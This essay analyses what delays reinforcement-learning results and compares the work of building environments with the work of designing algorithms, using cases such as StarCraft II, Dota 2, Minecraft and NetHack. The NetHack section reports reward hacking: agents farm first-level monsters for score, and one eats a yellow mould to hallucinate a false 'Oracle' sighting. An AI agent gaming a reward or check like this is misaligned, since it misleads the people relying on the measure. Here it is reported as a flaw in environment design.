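| Dota 2 | About 4 years | Early 2017 | One-on-one, August 2017; five-player, April 2019 | Valve | Up to 16 authors | Surgery; otherwise mainly larger scale |
| Four-legged robot | Isaac Gym, new | 2021 | ANYmal, 2021 | NVIDIA | | Terrain that adjusts to each robot's progress |
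| Software repair | Existing open-source software, various ages | SWE-Gym, 2024 | | Open-source developers and their employers | About 200 hours, excluding machine time | |
| NetHack | 33 years | 2020 | | Volunteers | 7 authors | |

In six of the nine cases, people outside AI research had paid for the simulator, usually because they wanted a game to play or sell. Researchers therefore got the largest piece of work free or nearly free. Comparing only the labour that went into interfaces and algorithms would greatly understate the work needed to build the environments.

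Author counts are weak evidence of the labour that went into even the interface. The StarCraft II paper lists 25 authors, including people who trained the first agents, and the 16 listed for Dota 2 worked on a system that combined the interface with the agent. An author may have contributed a week or a year. Only the Atari and software-repair rows are useful evidence about labour, and both figures are small.

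The longest delays came between the simulator and the interface. Stella existed for about 15 years before Naddaf connected a learning program to it. The work took him less than two years, and for most of the time before that, nobody was attempting it. Wissner-Gross's figures, including the 23 years for Q-learning, likewise measure how long an idea or a program went unused, not how long people worked on it. The disuse could be because something necessary was missing or simply because people weren't interested.

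### Indispensable, cost-saving or ready early

Every result needs the environment it was achieved in, so a more useful test is to ask what a capable group would have done if the environment had never appeared. If the group could not have reached a comparable result, the environment was *indispensable*. If it could have done so with more money or time, the environment was *resource-saving*. If the environment had been usable for years before the result, it was *ready early*, and something else had been missing.

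StarCraft II comes closest to being an indispensable environment. Only Blizzard could supply a Linux build of the game and hundreds of thousands of recordings from its servers, and AlphaStar did very badly without human data. A group could have tried the same thing with Brood War, but with fewer recordings and poorer tools. Atari was also hard to replace, because DeepMind's main claim was that a single design could learn dozens of games it had not been built for, and no other collection at the time could have tested that. But one student could have written the interface that the Atari games lacked, so its absence could hardly have delayed a determined laboratory for long.

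MuJoCo and Isaac Gym made training easier, but similar results were possible without them. Coulom had already trained a simulated swimmer without MuJoCo, and Roboschool later supported a running humanoid on another engine. Isaac Gym shortened training, but learned controllers could already cross difficult ground. Most of the recent collections of software-repair tasks were also not essential to the gains that followed them. SWE-Gym's small set was enough for most of the improvement that the far larger Scale-SWE produced.

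Some environments were ready before the methods needed to make progress on them. Montezuma's Revenge required better exploration, Brood War required deep reinforcement learning, and the checkable mathematics problems required stronger language models. Backgammon was also ready early, since its rules were easy to program long before Tesauro had a method for training his network.

Dota 2 is harder to classify. In one sense the environment was ready early. Valve already offered a bot interface, OpenAI had an agent learning within months, and the algorithm for the five-player system dates from 2017, so the main thing missing was training on a huge scale. But OpenAI kept finding faults and omissions in the environment as the agent improved, so the version that produced the final result did not exist until shortly before the match with OG.

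Minecraft is a recent example of an environment that was available before agents could finish it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had finished the game by killing its final boss, the Ender Dragon. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an existing open-source library for Minecraft bots. *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how Mineflayer gave the agents the locations of blocks and creatures and a plug-in planned their routes. They played on Easy and died 605 times. Hobbyists had reported earlier dragon kills by AI agents, with a fixed world or ready-made tools for the game. DeepMind wrote no new simulator for the experiment, which most likely came when it did because the language model had improved.

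### NetHack

NetHack is a free dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. The player descends through more than 50 levels, retrieves the Amulet of Yendor and carries it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a single mistake can end a run. Winning takes a human player roughly 10,000 to 100,000 turns. In 2020, Heinrich Küttler and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment, which gave learning programs access to the complete game. Gwern's reading list on NetHack links to a report of a fully automatic bot that won, so it is possible for a program to win.

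Six years later, learning agents still seldom get past the early levels, partly because of the reward. An agent almost never wins by accident, so it learns nothing from a reward for winning. Most researchers have used the game's own score instead, but Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can raise its score without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters.

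Substitute goals have loopholes too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which an agent had to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster on the screen changed appearance at each step. When one beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

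Matthews and colleagues rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the map, which is finite and leads down to the last level. Their method has two parts. A controller chooses five weights, and a second policy then acts to maximise

ρ₁ × map revealed + ρ₂ × levels climbed + ρ₃ × food eaten + ρ₄ × armour improved + ρ₅ × experience gained

for between 1 and 128 steps, after which the controller chooses again. It can, for instance, emphasise food when the character is hungry and climbing when it needs to retreat. They trained agents for 40 billion steps, 800 times as many as a full DQN run. The method overtook plain PPO after about 5 billion. It also found Sokoban, an early side branch that the player enters by going up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best method. Matthews and colleagues still call NetHack unsolved.

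Two other experiments help to separate the effect of the interface from that of the agent. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) kept the language models fixed and changed the actions available to them. A model using the ordinary interface chooses one game command at a time, while CodeHack lets it choose among 78 prewritten skills, such as exploring a level, fighting a monster or picking up armour, each of which carries out as many commands as it needs.

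They scored progress from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level reached. The figures below are averages over 14 models that received no further training.

| | Single commands | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 |

GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 3 percent of games with single commands and 84 percent with skills. Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models with PPO. Those that used skills gained about 2.7 dungeon levels, while those limited to single commands gained less than 0.4. The comparison somewhat favours skills, because both groups had the same number of decisions and one skill can last many game steps. The best model, which had first imitated a stronger one, made 5.25 percent progress.

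The interface released in 2020 was therefore far from ideal for language models. But CodeHack also plays part of the game for the model. People who knew the game wrote CodeHack's rules for fighting and exploring, much as OpenAI's staff wrote rules for buying items in Dota 2. CodeHack's skill library also has gaps. In one game, GPT-5 had to drop its gold to satisfy a guard, found no skill for this and went back to single commands.

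Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (*Agent Plasticity*, 2026) instead gave different models the same games and compared how much they learned. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after every ten games each model reviewed what had happened and could rewrite the notes, skills and Python tools it would use in the next ten. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. Claude Opus 5 went from about 1,500 to 1,900, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed near 700, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420. The Claude and GPT models used different agent software, so comparisons between them cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the software. Within the Claude family, the latest model finished with a score about eight times that of Opus 4.8. Score is also a poor measure of progress towards winning, as Matthews and colleagues explain.

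The NetHack environment was ready early, though better interfaces help. Agents have not come close to retrieving the Amulet, even with a better interface or 40 billion steps of practice.

### Kinds of delay

The number of years between publications doesn't show what people were waiting for. The cases include at least five kinds of delay, and more staff or faster programming would affect each kind differently.

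| Delay | Serial? | Can more people shorten it? | Would faster programming shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a product made for another purpose | Yes, for that product | Rarely | Only if researchers build a replacement |
| Reaching agreement with the owner | Yes | No | No |
| Programming the simulator and interface | Partly | Yes, once the common parts exist | Yes |
| Debugging that needs training runs | Mostly | A little | Only the repairs |
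| Simulation | Within each episode | No, but more machines can | Yes, if it makes the simulator faster |

Researchers can wait decades for a product, but waiting costs them no money and they can work on other problems in the meantime. They can avoid the wait by building their own worlds, as DeepMind did with XLand, but then they have to pay for the simulator themselves. They also lose two advantages of a popular game: it was designed independently of their own ideas about what is hard, and it provides a large supply of recorded human play.

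Getting an owner's agreement delays an environment less than it may seem from the dates. Nine months passed between DeepMind and Blizzard's announcement of the StarCraft II environment and its release, but programmers were working on it for at least part of that time. BWAPI's developers worked without permission, but their interface depended on one old version of the original StarCraft. Programmers could not change MuJoCo's licence, but they did build Roboschool as an alternative.

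Programming is the easiest part to divide among people. Once Naddaf had a working connection to the emulator, each additional game needed only its own scoring and ending rules, and 50 people could in principle have written the rules for 50 games at once. Physics engines are harder to divide because every part of the calculation affects the others. Coding agents have already shortened the programming for software-repair tasks and for fast copies of existing simulators, where the new code can be checked against the original program or its tests.

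Debugging through training is more stubborn. A fault in a reward may stay hidden until an agent is good enough to exploit it, as happened with the upside-down Lego brick. The next fault may appear only after someone has fixed the first and trained the agent again. If each round needs p days of programming and t days of training, then n rounds take

T = n (p + t)

Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with two days of programming and five of training. It takes 10 × 7 = 70 days. Making the programming ten times faster reduces this to 10 × 5.2 = 52 days. Making the training ten times faster instead reduces it to 10 × 2.5 = 25 days. Finding half of the faults before any training would halve the number of rounds, so the project would take 35 days at the original speeds.

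The numbers are invented, but each of the three remedies has a counterpart in practice. Coding agents reduce p. Simulators that run on graphics processors reduce t, as they did for ANYmal. Testing each part of the physics separately reduces n, and so does writing deliberately wrong software repairs to check whether a hidden test would catch them. Even with these remedies, developers still have to see what a trained agent does. For Dota 2, OpenAI had to monitor the agent's skill after each change to the environment.

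Money shortens simulation time more directly than it shortens other delays, until extra copies of the environment no longer help. Simulation time matters less when the agent is slow. In the Minecraft experiment, the agents had code running in the game for only about 40 percent of the time, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026). Its figures for the number of programs and their average length suggest only about a quarter. Either way, the agents spent most of the 27 hours reading results and deciding what to do next, so a faster version of Minecraft would have saved little time.

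### The same delays in algorithm design

Algorithm design has also depended on products made for other purposes. Deep learning researchers trained their networks on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Souza and colleagues date that industry's turning point to a 1999 chip. DeepMind trained DQN using code that other people had written for graphics processors.

Algorithm designers rarely need an owner's permission, because anyone can read a published formula and write a program from it. The code can also be short, as with PPO's clipping, which takes one line. Finding out that clipping works better than the alternatives took repeated training runs, and the formula T = n (p + t) applies here too. Since the programming time p is often small, faster programming should save a smaller share of the time in algorithm design than in building a new simulator, unless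 it also speeds up the experiments.

Researchers with enough machines can test many settings at once, as DeepMind did with its first StarCraft II networks. But they have to wait for an algorithm's results before they can use them to improve it. They also can't schedule new ideas. The natural policy gradient appeared in 2002 and TRPO in 2015, but the 13-year gap is not a measure of how long the work took.

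Matthews and colleagues' work on NetHack shows how slow experiments can limit algorithm design. At 100,000 steps a second, a run of 40 billion steps would take 4.6 days, and they ran each method five times. To test how much weight agents should give to distant rewards, they used shorter runs of 8 billion steps. They could not feasibly run other hierarchical methods long enough to compare them with their own, so it is unknown whether any of those would have done better. A faster NetHack would help answer that question without requiring a new algorithm.

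The shorter experiments led Matthews and colleagues to change their explanation of why the method worked. They concluded that the controller, which sets goals for the agent, mainly helped the agent explore. Researchers usually expect such a controller to help an agent plan far ahead. If that explained the results here, the method should have done worse when the controller gave little weight to distant rewards, but its performance hardly changed and it still beat the best version of plain PPO.

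Environments that need little compute shorten this kind of work because they let researchers discard bad ideas early. CIFAR-10 has done this for image recognition, as have cart-pole and the MuJoCo hopper for reinforcement learning. But an idea that works on the hopper may fail on a harder task, and researchers can find that out only by running the more compute-intensive experiment.

A good algorithm can serve many environments. OpenAI used PPO for Dota 2, Rudin and colleagues used it for ANYmal, and Cupiał and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues still built on it for NetHack in 2026, nine years after its publication. Each project needed its own simulator, interface and rewards. This is a reason to expect environment building to take more total labour than algorithm design, though neither explains why a particular result came when it did.
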